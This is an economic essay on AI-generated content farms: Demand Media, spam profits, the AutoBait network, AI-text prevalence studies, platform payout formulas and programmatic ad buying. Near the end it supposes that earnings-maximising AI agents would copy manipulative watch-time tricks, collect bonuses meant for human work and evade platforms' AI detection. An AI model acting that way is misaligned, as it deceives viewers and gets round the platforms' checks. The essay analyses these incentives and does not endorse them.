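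The paid-work view implies that income should rise as clients accept more of what agents produce. The first self-supporting agents would probably do work that is easy to check, and they would earn more from customers' fees than from ads. Profits might still stay low if copies of the same agent compete and drive prices down. But if agents can pass half the projects in the Remote Labor Index and still get most of their money from ads or their operators, then something other than a lack of ability was limiting their income from paid work.

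The two views also imply different outcomes if Upwork banned agents. On the gatekeeper view, most agents working there would lose their income. If paid work is the better comparison, a client who liked an agent's work would have a reason to hire that agent elsewhere.

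## Does cheaper content bring more profit?

Demand Media estimated what an article would earn before it paid anyone to write it. Its software first matched popular search terms with advertisers' keywords, as WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina* explains. A second program then turned each promising term into a title. In an example from Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*, "2009 Chevy Corvette" became "cost of 2009 Corvette". The program also looked up how much ad revenue earlier titles with similar words had brought in. Titles with "best" or "how to" had done well, while those with "history of" had done badly. The result was a topic and its "lifetime value", the amount of money the company expected to make from it.

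Demand Media cut the cost of an article to fit what advertisers would pay, according to Poynter, a journalism institute. Many publishers instead decide the cost first and then look for ads to cover it. More than 10,000 freelancers produced about 4,000 articles and videos a day for Demand Media. Nicholas Spangler, who had lost his job as a newspaper reporter, tried the work in July 2010 and described it in CJR's *In Demand* (2010). Most articles paid between $3 and $15. He spent three hours on a $15 article about a medicinal plant, and made $360 in a little over forty hours. A faster writer, who had published about 7,000 pieces, told him she could make $60 an hour.

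The articles themselves seemed profitable. When Demand Media applied to sell shares to the public in August 2010, it reported a 58% internal rate of return on the articles that its how-to site, eHow, published in the third quarter of 2008. An internal rate of return is a yearly rate of profit that accounts for when the money arrives. If these articles earned money at a steady pace, each dollar spent on them had brought back about $1.50 by June 2010. But Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010), a blog post on the filing, points out that the company may have picked its best quarter.

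Demand Media as a whole lost $22 million in 2009 on revenue of $198 million, and 45% of that revenue came from registering domain names, not from content, according to *Unprofitable Demand Media files for IPO* (Cowley, 2010). *Demand Media* (TheDomains, 2010) quotes the company's admission that it had lost money every year since its founding in 2006. The articles may still have been a good investment, because a growing farm pays its writers at once and then waits years for the ad money.

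Cheaper writing might not have helped Demand Media much. At $15 each, 4,000 items a day would have cost about $22 million a year, roughly the same as the company's loss. Even if the writing had been free, the company would only have broken even, because it would still have had nearly $200 million of other costs. This estimate is rough because some articles cost only $3, videos may have cost more, and part of the other costs came from the domain business.

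Rivals could hire cheap writers too. By early 2011, Yahoo and AOL were introducing their own versions of the business, according to an article that Low (2011) reposted. The internet scholar Clay Shirky told CJR that Demand Media could be in trouble if a competitor offered slightly better articles at the same price.

### Spam at market prices

Email spam shows what can happen when content costs almost nothing. In 2008, people outside the business could only guess at its earnings, and one widely quoted expert thought that a single network was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) found a way to measure what spam earned.

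The researchers studied Storm, a botnet, or network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's owners sent instructions through intermediate machines to thousands of others, which then sent the spam. The researchers set up eight of the intermediate machines and replaced the web links in the instructions passing through them, so that some of Storm's spam led to the researchers' own copy of an online pharmacy. They sent no extra spam. When a visitor clicked to check out, the site recorded what was in the basket and showed an error message, so nobody paid anything.

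Over 26 days the researchers followed about 348 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly 83 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million emails. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

Kanich and colleagues put the market price of sending spam at just under $80 per million emails, so anyone who hired a spammer for this campaign would have paid more than $25,000. The sales would have covered about a tenth of that. Online pharmacies typically kept around half of each sale, which would have left the advertiser about $1,400. To break even, the advertiser would have had to pay about $4 per million emails, a twentieth of the market price.

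So spam at market prices lost money, at least in this campaign. The sample is only 28 sales, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their sales rate to other spam, but twice as many sales would still have left a heavy loss.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. The researchers suggest that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves, so they didn't have to pay the market price for sending the emails. The pharmacy emails went to the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread the botnet, which only its owners had reason to send. The owners' main expense would have been the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers. Since the study covered only about 1.5% of Storm, the whole network might have sold $3.5 million of drugs a year, with half going to its owners. Every spammer could write an email for almost nothing, and the profit probably went to those who could also deliver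 it cheaply.

### AutoBait's $2.25 articles

Language models have since cut the cost of writing articles, as email cut the cost of sending advertising letters. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe AutoBait, the network behind the $2.25 estimate, as more than 200 made-for-advertising sites. Each site looked like an independent lifestyle blog, but they all used the same AI-generated articles and pictures. The operators had left their prompts in the sites' code, where any visitor could read them.

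The prompts asked for slide shows with the most shocking slides near the front. Each slide needed a blunt headline, such as "A mole with a funny shape", a paragraph of 50 to 70 words and a picture that looked like a phone photo. A slide cost 4 cents to generate, so the longest articles, with 56 slides, cost just under $2.25. For that price the operators got around 3,000 words and 56 pictures. Demand Media had paid its writers up to seven times as much for the text alone.

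AutoBait's operators used an AI model as a tool to fill in their templates. Nothing in the exposed code suggests that the model chose the business or handled the money.

Nagornov and colleagues write that once the ads have covered the cost of an article, "Everything else is pure margin." They work for DoubleVerify, which sells advertisers protection from such sites and promotes it on the same page, so the company benefits if AI slop looks like a big and profitable problem. They also didn't measure AutoBait's profit, and their calculation leaves out the cost of attracting visitors. AutoBait may have got some visitors for free. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reports that many of the domains once hosted real sites whose owners let the registration lapse, so AutoBait could take over whatever traffic they still had.

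The researchers' own figures are consistent with a much smaller profit. They say that AutoBait's ads appeared tens of millions of times. If the true number was 50 million and the operators received $1 per thousand ads, both of which are guesses, their revenue would have been $50,000, enough to pay for about 22,000 of the longest articles. But according to DoubleVerify, a network like this can publish tens of thousands of pages in a month. AutoBait may have been very profitable, or it may barely have covered the cost of its pictures. DoubleVerify estimated another slop network's revenue in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, also before costs, according to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*.

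### When everyone's costs fall

A farm saves $12.75 when it replaces a $15 article with a $2.25 one. Whether it keeps that saving depends on how many other farms can do the same, as a simple economic model shows.

Suppose that farms compete for *A* visits a month, that each visit earns *r*, and that an article costs *c*. If *N* articles split the visits equally, then

profit per article = *rA*/*N* − *c*

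While this is above zero, somebody can make money by publishing another article. If nothing prevents them (economists call this free entry), new articles keep coming until the profit has gone, at

*N* = *rA*/*c*

Suppose content farms share 9 million visits that earn $5 per thousand, or $45,000 in total. If an article costs $15, that revenue covers 3,000 articles with 3,000 visits each. If the cost drops to $2.25, it covers 20,000 articles with 450 visits each. Total profit is zero in both cases because the farms spend the whole $45,000 on articles.

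The move from one cost to the other is not so painless. The table follows the same $45,000 as cheap articles arrive.

| Articles | Visits per article | Revenue per article | Profit if the article cost $15 | Profit if it cost $2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $15.00 | $0 | $12.75 |
| 10,000 | 900 | $4.50 | −$10.50 | $2.25 |
| 20,000 | 450 | $2.25 | −$12.75 | $0 |

The first farm to use AI makes $12.75 on each article, because its rivals are still paying writers and there are still only about 3,000 articles. Farms with human writers start losing money as soon as the number of articles rises. By the time there are 20,000, a farm needs AI just to break even.

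AI agents would face the same competition. Cheaper articles might let more agents support themselves, but if the price of AI fell again, the agents would publish more articles and still only break even.

Even if writing cost nothing, a farm's other expenses would limit the number of articles. If each article also needed $1 for hosting and replacement accounts, cutting the cost of writing from $2.25 to zero would raise the number of articles from about 13,800 to 45,000. The extra dollar would then be the farm's only cost, and a farm that could cut it to 80 cents would have an advantage over the rest.

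### Which farms could still make money

In the model, every farm has the same costs and gets the same number of visits per article, anyone can enter, and the total number of visits is fixed. Farms can make lasting profits where one of these assumptions is wrong.

Farms have different costs. If most pay $2.25 for an article and one pays $1.25, that farm can make a dollar on each article even when its rivals make nothing. The advantage lasts only as long as the others can't copy it. Anyone can buy the image model that AutoBait used, so cheap pictures are unlikely to give a farm a lasting advantage. Its own botnet, or an old domain that still gets visitors, is harder to copy.

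Visits are also spread unequally across articles. Suppose that a tenth of the 20,000 articles receive nine-tenths of the visits. Those 2,000 articles earn $20.25 each, and the other 18,000 earn 25 cents each. Average profit is still zero, but a farm that could predict which articles would succeed might do very well. Demand Media tried to do this with its lifetime values. An agent with good judgement about topics could have the same advantage, unless its rivals run on the same model and choose the same topics.

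A growing pool can bring profits for a while. Spangler was offered the title "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies", which no newspaper would have assigned. An article like that may attract visits that no other page was getting. If the pool doubled to $90,000, the 20,000 articles would each make $2.25 in profit until another 20,000 were added. Profits would last only if visits kept growing faster than the number of articles. Shirky thought the supply of questions worth answering would eventually run out, but didn't know whether it would take two years or fifty.

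Finally, a search engine or ad network may limit entry. If it kept the number of articles down to 10,000, they would earn a combined profit of $22,500 a month. Removing half of the farms could therefore make the rest more profitable, if readers moved to them and not to better sites. This complicates the gatekeeper view, because strict rules might benefit an agent that gets past them.

### How much AI text there is, and who finds it

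If the model is roughly right, cheap writing should have led to many more articles without a matching rise in visits. AI text has clearly increased. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) took monthly samples of newly published websites from the Internet Archive, kept those with at least one English paragraph of 100 words or more, and ran that text through an AI detector. It classed almost none of the sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about 35% by mid-2025.

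The share is higher for articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports on a study by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results. Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles and listicles through three AI detectors. The share of new articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. It then stayed close to half until the data ended in March 2026.

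In the model, entry would stop like this once there was no profit left. Similarly, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, an earlier version of the study, suggests that publishers had found AI articles did poorly in search. But the number of AI articles could still be rising, since AI's share would stay at half if people and machines both published twice as many. Detectors may also miss text from newer models, although GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* puts the average error rates in Graphite's study below 2%. GPTZero made one of the three detectors used in that study.

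Estimates for the whole web, old pages included, vary much more. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-language pages a month later was 32.8%. Both teams used the same detector and web archive, but Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and corrected for AI text that the detector misses. The gap is smaller for recent pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release, though they could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages.

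The growth has also sped up. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This is consistent with Graphite's flat line, because if half of new pages come from AI and only a quarter of existing ones do, the overall share keeps rising.

None of these studies counts content farms separately from other sites that use AI. He and Govindan come closer to measuring what happens when a site switches to AI, by comparing how many new pages the Internet Archive had saved from each site before and after ChatGPT's release. The typical number rose to 2.3 times its earlier level for sites that became AI-dominated and fell to 0.7 times for other sites. This fits the prediction that cheaper writing leads to more pages, although the Archive doesn't save everything, and sites that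 planned to grow may have been more eager to adopt AI.

Readers are harder to count. In October 2025, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reported Graphite's finding that people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search and AI had generated 14%. The AI articles also tended to rank lower. If AI and people were publishing equal numbers of articles, an AI article was about a sixth as likely as a human one to rank. AI had generated 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

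That probably overstates the handicap. Google's results include many years of articles from before 2023, almost all written by people. Older articles have also had more time to collect links from other sites, which help a page rank. A fairer test would compare articles of the same age.

Bing's results look better for the farms. He and Govindan found at least one AI-dominated site in the top ten results for 43.8% of their how-to searches in 2025. Such sites made up 13.6% of all the sites in the results, compared with 7.3% of their general web sample. He and Govindan attribute the difference mainly to timing, because the general sample goes back to 2020, but the figures don't suggest that Bing was keeping AI-dominated sites out. The nearly equal ranks they found are weaker evidence, because they cover only sites that had already reached the top 20 and leave out any that Bing had pushed further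 down.

Most of the new AI text is on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by how many links point to them and how important those links are. By August 2026, AI text was on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked group, which includes WordPress.org and Harvard. The two least-linked groups accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since 2021, but they also hold about 70% of all pages. They include ordinary small sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

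There is also some evidence that AI-written sites resemble each other, which would make them more likely to compete for the same visitors. Dolezal and colleagues compared the meaning of pairs of websites and found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to each other than the rest were. But two AI-written sites picked at random still have very little in common, since the average similarity was only 0.07 for these sites and 0.05 for the rest, where identical texts would score 1.

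This evidence supports the model's prediction about volume better than its prediction about readers. Neither Graphite nor He and Govindan measured visits, and an article can appear in search results without being visited. The best test would be to check whether visits per article fell as the number of articles rose, using the traffic records of a few hundred farms from 2022 onwards. The farms' owners and the ad networks that pay them have those records.

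AI-dominated sites may also earn less from each visit. Raptive, Mediavine and two similar ad companies are choosier about the sites they accept or use more elaborate auctions to raise revenue. He and Govindan found their ads on 3.7% of AI-dominated sites and 6.3% of others. Only 3.1% of AI-dominated sites asked readers for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of the rest. One group of 32 nearly identical sites carried no ads, but all linked to sites in a Russian network called SAPE. SAPE's customers pay for links to rise in search results, so articles like these can make money even if nobody reads them.

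## How platform payouts shape what farms make

In its first few years of paying creators, TikTok paid so little that content farms had hardly any reason to make videos for the money. A comedian told Fortune (2023) that his videos had averaged 2 million views a month since he joined TikTok's Creator Fund in spring 2021, and that the fund had paid him "a couple hundred bucks" in total. That is less than a cent per thousand views. In February 2023, TikTok began testing a new scheme for videos longer than a minute. By July, creators told Fortune (2023) they were making thousands of dollars a month from it, and one said that many others had switched to "one-minute-plus videos".

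Most of these people had a style or subject of their own, and they still changed what they made. A farm's owner has no such attachment and should be even quicker to switch to whatever pays better.

TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) describes the permanent version of the scheme. Payment depends on originality, how long people watch, how much they like, comment and share, and whether the video matches popular searches. TikTok also pays extra for the ads that an account's audience watches, but doesn't say how much each factor counts. Creators must be at least 18 and have 10,000 followers, in addition to the recent views mentioned earlier. According to Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok's Creator Rewards Program*, each video also needs 1,000 views in TikTok's main feed.

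Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed people who make AI videos for platforms like this. A TikTok search for "pet dance motorcycle" brought up hundreds of AI-generated animals doing the same dance from the same template, and many of the videos had tens of millions of views. Other creators avoid guessing what people will watch by taking popular videos from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and adding AI narration in languages such as French or Swedish.

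None of this looks very original. Perhaps originality matters little in practice, or perhaps the dancing pet videos earn nothing directly and only attract the followers an account needs to qualify for payouts.

### Facebook, from invented news to AI pictures

In 2016 BuzzFeed News found more than 100 pro-Trump websites run from Veles, a town of about 45,000 people in Macedonia. Many of their stories were false. The young people behind the sites wrote or copied the stories without AI, spread them on Facebook and earned money from ads on their sites through services such as AdSense. Some had tried writing for supporters of Bernie Sanders, but stories for Trump supporters spread better. They wrote for Americans because advertisers pay more to reach them. Facebook's feed determined which stories found readers, AdSense paid for the visits, and neither penalized false stories.

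Facebook later paid publishers more directly through Instant Articles, which opened news stories inside the Facebook app and gave publishers a share of the ad money. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that six of the ten publishers with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar in 2015 were legitimate news outlets. Facebook opened Instant Articles to publishers worldwide in 2016. A year later only two of the top ten were legitimate, and by 2018 none were, as clickbait pages had taken over. The timing suggests that the payments helped these pages, although millions of people in Myanmar were also coming online in those years and might have clicked on such stories anyway. Facebook closed Instant Articles in 2023.

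By then Facebook was also paying bonuses for posts that did well, including photos. In October 2024 it began merging its bonuses and video schemes into one programme, Facebook Content Monetization, which pays for videos, photos and text posts according to their performance. At first, creators could join only by invitation.

Farms responded with pictures, which AI can make for a few cents. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The pages had drawn hundreds of millions of likes, comments and shares, and one picture reached 40 million views. Some of the pages sent people to websites full of ads, and others appeared to be scams, but 404 Media traced many similar images to people in India and elsewhere who were making them for Facebook's bonuses. As Li and Banks note, a Facebook vice president has said that the company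 treats AI slop the same as content made by people.

### YouTube's pool and its sleeping viewers

YouTube pays for Shorts out of a common pool. Each month it adds up the money from ads that run between Shorts, sets some aside for music rights, and divides the rest among paid creators by their share of views in each country. Each creator keeps 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's own example, Shorts in one country get 100 million views and earn £100,000. A fifth of those Shorts use one music track, so £10,000 goes to music rights. A creator with 1 million views is allocated 1% of the remaining £90,000, which is £900, and keeps £405, or about 40p per thousand views.

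This sum does not depend on how much work a Short took. The formula also spreads the cost of music over everybody. If the creator in the example had used no music and then added a track to every Short, the pool would shrink by £500 but the creator would lose only £2.25, so there is almost no financial reason to leave the music out.

Small changes to the pool can decide which formats are worth making. YouTube began testing still images in the Shorts feed in December 2025. Naidu (2026) reports in *YouTube excludes Image Posts as revenue source for Shorts creators* that in April YouTube excluded the ad money associated with these images from the pool. If YouTube had paid for them, it would probably have attracted the same kind of AI images that Facebook did.

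Long videos carry their own ads, and YouTube shares part of its subscription revenue according to watch time, so a channel can earn more when people leave a video running. Roytburg (2025) profiles Adavia Davis, who runs five channels, in Fortune. His most profitable channel, "Boring History", offers six-hour documentaries to fall asleep to. Software generates the scripts, the pictures and a soothing British narrator, and a video can cost as little as $60. Davis says many of his viewers are asleep. They add hours of watch time even though they aren't following the script.

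Davis has also flashed a spider on screen for a split second so viewers would rewind to check what they saw, and misspelled words so they would stop to correct him. He told Roytburg that he does everything he can to "trick watch time", because that is what pays. He is a person using AI tools, and he spends about two hours a day overseeing the channels while small salaried teams do the rest.

To join the Partner Program, a channel needs the subscribers and viewing described earlier. Viewing that comes from ad campaigns doesn't count, so a farm can't qualify by buying ads, though an MFA site can buy its visitors that way. YouTube's automated systems and human reviewers then examine the channel, which usually takes about a month. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on the newest and most popular videos.

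YouTube refuses to pay for templated videos, stories that rely on shock or on animals in distress, and AI characters posing as doctors or financial advisers. Tubefilter (2026) describes the July 2026 wording as a clearer statement of existing rules. Apart from the one on AI characters, these rules mostly concern what a video is like to watch. YouTube explicitly allows creators to use AI to bring an invented character to life.

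### Where the $117 million comes from

The most widely quoted estimates of AI slop on YouTube come from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a video-editing company, which uses data from October 2025. Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through 500 Shorts, of which 104, or 21%, were AI-generated. It also went through the 100 top trending channels in every country and picked out the slop channels by hand. The Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reports that Kapwing found 278 slop channels among 15,000, and that those 278 had over 63 billion views in total. According to Roytburg, Kapwing estimates that they earn $117 million a year in ad revenue.

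The 21% figure comes from one account's feed. The 500 Shorts weren't a random sample, because YouTube chooses what to show next partly by how the viewer reacted to earlier videos. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. The count also covers only Shorts and includes any AI-generated video, good or bad. The evidence doesn't support the Daily Dot's headline that 20% of YouTube videos are low-quality AI slop. Kapwing classed fewer than 2% of the trending channels as slop.

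The revenue estimate is less reliable. Kapwing took the midpoint of the income range that Social Blade, a statistics site, calculates from each channel's views. The top earner by this method is Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, at $4.25 million a year. It had 2.07 billion views, so the estimate assumes about $2 per thousand views.

If those views came from Shorts, the 40p per thousand in YouTube's example would earn the channel about £840,000, roughly a quarter as much. That rate is hypothetical, and the real one could be even lower because ads in India tend to be cheap. Kapwing also didn't know whether the channels were being paid.

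Even if the $117 million figure were right, the average would be about $420,000 per channel, and Kapwing found these channels because they were already popular. The study didn't count the channels that nobody watched, so a newcomer can't expect to earn that much. The view counts are more reliable, and they show that very repetitive AI videos can attract an enormous audience.

### Why operators sell courses

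Xiaonan, whom Tang and Wikström interviewed, turned to AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each, and said in a live-streamed tutorial with more than 1,000 viewers that he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in July. He and two partners sell classes on making AI videos, and he also shares his best prompts and hashtags in a private chat group for a fee. Many of his students are housewives, college students or unemployed. Another creator told the researchers that some of them also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street.

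Davis offers an online course too. If their channels are so profitable, why do these men train their own competitors?

Xiaonan's six accounts bring in about $900 a month each, by his figures. If new accounts would reliably earn the same, he could keep opening them and not share his methods. Teaching makes more sense if the next account would earn much less, or if rivals will soon copy him anyway. The fees needn't be large. In a hypothetical example, 200 students paying $50 each would bring in $10,000, more than the $5,500 he would lose if their videos cost him a month of TikTok income.

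Davis once posted a tutorial on how he made his sleep videos, to promote TubeGen, the software his business partner built. Within days, scores of imitators were posting similar sleep videos. He calls posting the tutorial the biggest mistake of his career. He expects individuals to make meaningful profits from long AI videos only until about 2027, when he thinks large media companies will take over any format that works. The free-entry model in the previous section predicts this.

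The courses could have a more innocent explanation, since a recorded lesson costs almost nothing to resell and many people teach a trade while still making a good living from it. So the courses don't prove that farms lose money, but they suggest that one more account is worth less than the average income implies.

Selling courses also gives operators a reason to exaggerate their earnings, because a high income attracts customers. Xiaonan stated his earnings to an audience of potential customers. Davis's figures are better supported, since Roytburg saw screenshots of his analytics and records of his AdSense payments. But the $700,000 a year in her headline is revenue before costs. Davis put his costs at about $6,500 a month, mostly for his teams, which would leave him a margin of 85% or more. At $60 a video, $6,500 would buy only 108 videos a month, or fewer than four a day across five channels,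 with nothing left for the teams. Unless he posts less often than that or most of his videos are much cheaper, his costs must be higher than he said.

An agent that searches the web for ways to make money will find many claims like these and few accounts from people who gave up. If it believes the claims, it will expect far too much income from its first channel.

### Paying for what AI leaves out

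A platform could change its payout formula to reward content that farms don't make. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a bonus for every item whose revenue passes a set level. The bonus depends only on revenue, so the platform doesn't need an AI detector.

In the model, a creator can make one item by hand, at a cost, to suit her own taste, or take an item from an AI model for nothing. She can't choose what the AI gives her, and it produces some kinds of item more often than viewers want them. An item's revenue depends on how scarce its kind is:

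creator's revenue = (1 − *γ*) × (*p*/*q*)^*α*

Here *γ* is the platform's share of the money, *p* is the share of viewers who want this kind of item, and *q* is the share of items that are of this kind. The exponent *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises revenue. If *α* is a half, a kind whose share of viewers is four times its share of items earns twice as much as a kind whose two shares are equal. The kinds AI makes most become so plentiful that they earn little. The bonus goes to the neglected kinds, which makes it worthwhile for some creators to make them by hand.

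In the paper's simplest example, viewers divide evenly between two kinds, and handmade work costs exactly what an item earns when supply matches demand. Suppose that the AI produces one kind 90% of the time. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| | No bonus | Bonus worth 41% of an item's normal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Items made by hand | 5% | 14% |
| Items for the neglected half of the viewers | 14% | 22% |

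The bonus serves viewers better and nearly triples human work, although about two-fifths of the bonus money goes to AI items of the scarce kind. Chaimanowong argues that a well-chosen bonus can raise the platform's profit, but in this example a bonus of that size does so only if the platform keeps more than about 72% of the revenue. Even a tiny bonus would require about 64%. YouTube keeps 55% of the money allotted to Shorts creators and 45% for long videos, so it would lose money on the bonus in this example.

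The model also assumes that people who use AI can't steer it towards whatever sells. Chaimanowong defends this by treating each market as already narrow, such as pictures of a dog with a tennis ball, and by arguing that more careful prompting takes effort. That seems reasonable for a person in a hurry, but an agent could find out with little effort which pictures were scarce, generate those and collect the bonus meant to pay for human work.

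Platforms can also require creators to disclose their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) analyzes when such a rule benefits the platform. In its model, viewers value a video less if it has an AI label, and the size of this drop varies between creators. The platform's AI detector makes mistakes, but creators caught hiding AI use face a penalty and lose some of their viewers' trust.

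Suppose an AI video is as good as a human one but would lose half its appeal if labelled, and a detector catches 60% of AI videos. Without a disclosure rule, the video earns on average 70% of what it would earn unlabelled. With an honest label, it earns 50%. If getting caught reduces its remaining appeal by another fifth, hiding the AI still earns more than labelling it, unless the penalty for being caught exceeds about 23% of the unlabelled earnings.

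Wu and colleagues find that requiring creators to disclose AI use benefits the platform only when AI videos are moderately good and moderately cheap to make. If the videos are poor, the rule discourages creators from using AI without improving the platform much. If they are excellent, labels put viewers off videos that would have earned the platform a lot of money, and the platform's best penalty for hiding AI use falls to zero. Creators as a group always earn less under the rule.

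Each creator in this model makes a single video, so nobody who gets caught can start again, but some of the people Tang and Wikström interviewed run dozens of accounts. The model also relies on viewers caring about the label, which is unlikely when a video plays while they sleep.

### What an agent would make

Cao (2026) calls payments like these "source-blind rewards" in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*. The formula generally pays two videos the same if they hold the same amount of attention. AI labels do little to change this, since YouTube says disclosing AI use doesn't affect a video's reach or its eligibility to earn money.

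An agent told to earn as much as it can from such a formula has the same incentives as Davis, who makes six-hour sleep videos for YouTube, and the people who run Facebook's picture pages, who post AI images there, so it should end up with much the same formats. It may find them sooner than a person would, because it can try more versions in a day and doesn't get bored. This is an inference from how people with AI tools behave, as none of the operators described here was an agent acting alone.

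The inference would fail if platforms based payment on how a video was made and could enforce the rule. YouTube's ban on paying AI doctors is a small step in that direction. Storrito's *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility* says that TikTok no longer pays for videos made entirely by AI, but Storrito is a third party that sells a tool for posting to Instagram, and TikTok's 2024 announcement contains no such rule. Even if TikTok has adopted one, an agent could earn money from videos that TikTok failed to recognise as AI-made.

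Crowding could also lead agents to diversify. When hundreds of channels make history videos to fall asleep to, the next one earns little, so a capable agent would look for another subject or language. Agents' videos would then share whatever features the payout formula rewards, such as length and a gripping first few seconds, but cover different subjects. An agent that can't tell what pays might behave differently. A new YouTube channel earns no ad money until it qualifies, so at first its agent can only copy channels that look successful, and the most visible ones may not be the most profitable.

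An agent's instructions also affect what it makes. If its operator or the company behind its model forbids manipulative tricks, it might leave out the spider even though including it would earn money.

From February 1, 2027, a YouTube channel will earn money from Shorts only if it has had 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. At the rate in YouTube's example, that many views are worth about £4,000. An operator with 12 million views on one channel will be paid for all of them, but will get nothing if they are spread evenly over six channels. Smaller channels can still earn money from long videos. The change is a good test of whether agents follow payouts. If they do, they should merge their small channels or switch to long videos within a few months. If they keep making the same Shorts for small channels, something other than the payout formula is guiding them.

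## Why advertisers keep paying for farmed pages

One company sets YouTube's payout formula and can inspect every channel it pays. On the open web, meaning ordinary sites outside the big platforms, the money comes from thousands of advertisers, and most of them couldn't name the sites that receive it. The Association of National Advertisers' *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) found that the average participating advertiser had run ads on 44,000 websites.

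### From a shampoo brand to a page about eggs

Suppose a shampoo brand wants to reach parents. It gives an advertising agency a budget and some targets, such as a price per thousand ads and the share of ads that must appear on screen. The agency enters these into a buying platform, which bids for ad space automatically.

When a parent opens a page about boiled eggs, code on the page offers each ad slot to one or more exchanges, which run the auctions. A site too small for its own contract with an exchange can use a reseller, which offers slots from many sites under its own account, so the same slot may be on sale in several places at once. The exchange sends the buying platforms the site's address, the size of the slot and some information about the reader. The platforms have a fraction of a second to bid, and the winner's ad loads. Code from a verification firm such as DoubleVerify often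 loads with the ad and records whether it appeared on screen and whether the visitor looked like a bot.

Nobody at the brand picked the egg site, and the contracts make it hard to trace the money afterwards. Kroll, an investigations firm that interviewed people in the trade for the ANA, found that each contract generally covers only one step in the chain. The brand has a contract with its agency, the agency with the buying platform, the platform with the exchange, and the exchange with the site. The brand usually has no right to see any contract but its own.

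Most of the companies in between take a cut of whatever the brand spends. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) follows the spending of 66 advertisers. For the half of them that got less for their money, every $1,000 entering a buying platform in early 2026 was split like this:

| Who receives it | Share of $1,000 | What happens if buyers drop the site |
|---|---|---|
| Buying platform | $82 | Earns the same fee on another site |
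| Suppliers of data about readers | $50 | Earn the same on another site |
| Other buying services | $45 | Earn much the same on another site |
| Exchange | $118 | Loses its fee unless the next site uses it too |
| The site and any reseller | $705 | Lose all of it |

The last column assumes that the brand spends its whole budget whatever happens. If so, a buying platform loses little by refusing farms, while an exchange that refuses them may lose business to one that doesn't. Agencies, which charge separately, may also lose money. Kroll found that their performance pay often depends on how much they save the client, and dropping cheap pages reduces those savings.

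### Why farmed pages get good grades

Buyers judge ad space mainly by three measures. Viewability is the share of ads that appear on screen, invalid traffic is the share of ads served to bots and other fake visitors, and brand safety is whether the page avoids subjects such as violence. A slide show about eggs can do well on all three, because real people look at it and the subject is inoffensive. PPC Land (2026) points out that the standard measures don't cover whether a human wrote the page.

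Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites are also cheap. The ANA's full report of December 2023, which Adalytics quotes, said that their ads cost 25% less than other sites' ads, and that low prices and good grades together attract bidding algorithms. Suppose 1,000 ads cost $4 on a newspaper's site, where 60% of them appear on screen, and $3 on an MFA site, where 75% do. A thousand visible ads then cost $6.67 from the newspaper and $4 from the MFA site, so a program set to buy visible ads at the lowest price will buy from the MFA site.

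The brand may still be getting a bad deal. According to Jounce Media, a research firm that the ANA cites, ads on MFA sites are at least 50% less likely than average to be credited with a sale. If an ad costs 25% less but produces half as many sales, each sale costs 50% more. But many brands can't tell which ad led to a sale, and people in the industry told Kroll that buyers who stay within budget and hit their targets look successful.

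Even a suspicious buyer who visits an MFA site may not see the problem. DeepSee, a firm that classifies websites for advertisers, found that many of these sites remove their ads when someone types in the address but fill the page with them when the visitor arrives through a paid link. Adalytics recorded one article showing a single reader 2,117 ads for the tax firm H&R Block in less than an hour. On another MFA site, the supermarket chain Kroger paid about $5.49 to reach one person.

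### Buying visitors for less than they bring in

The business of an MFA site is ad arbitrage, which means buying visits for less than the ads on the page bring in:

profit per visit = (ads shown × revenue per ad) − price of the visit

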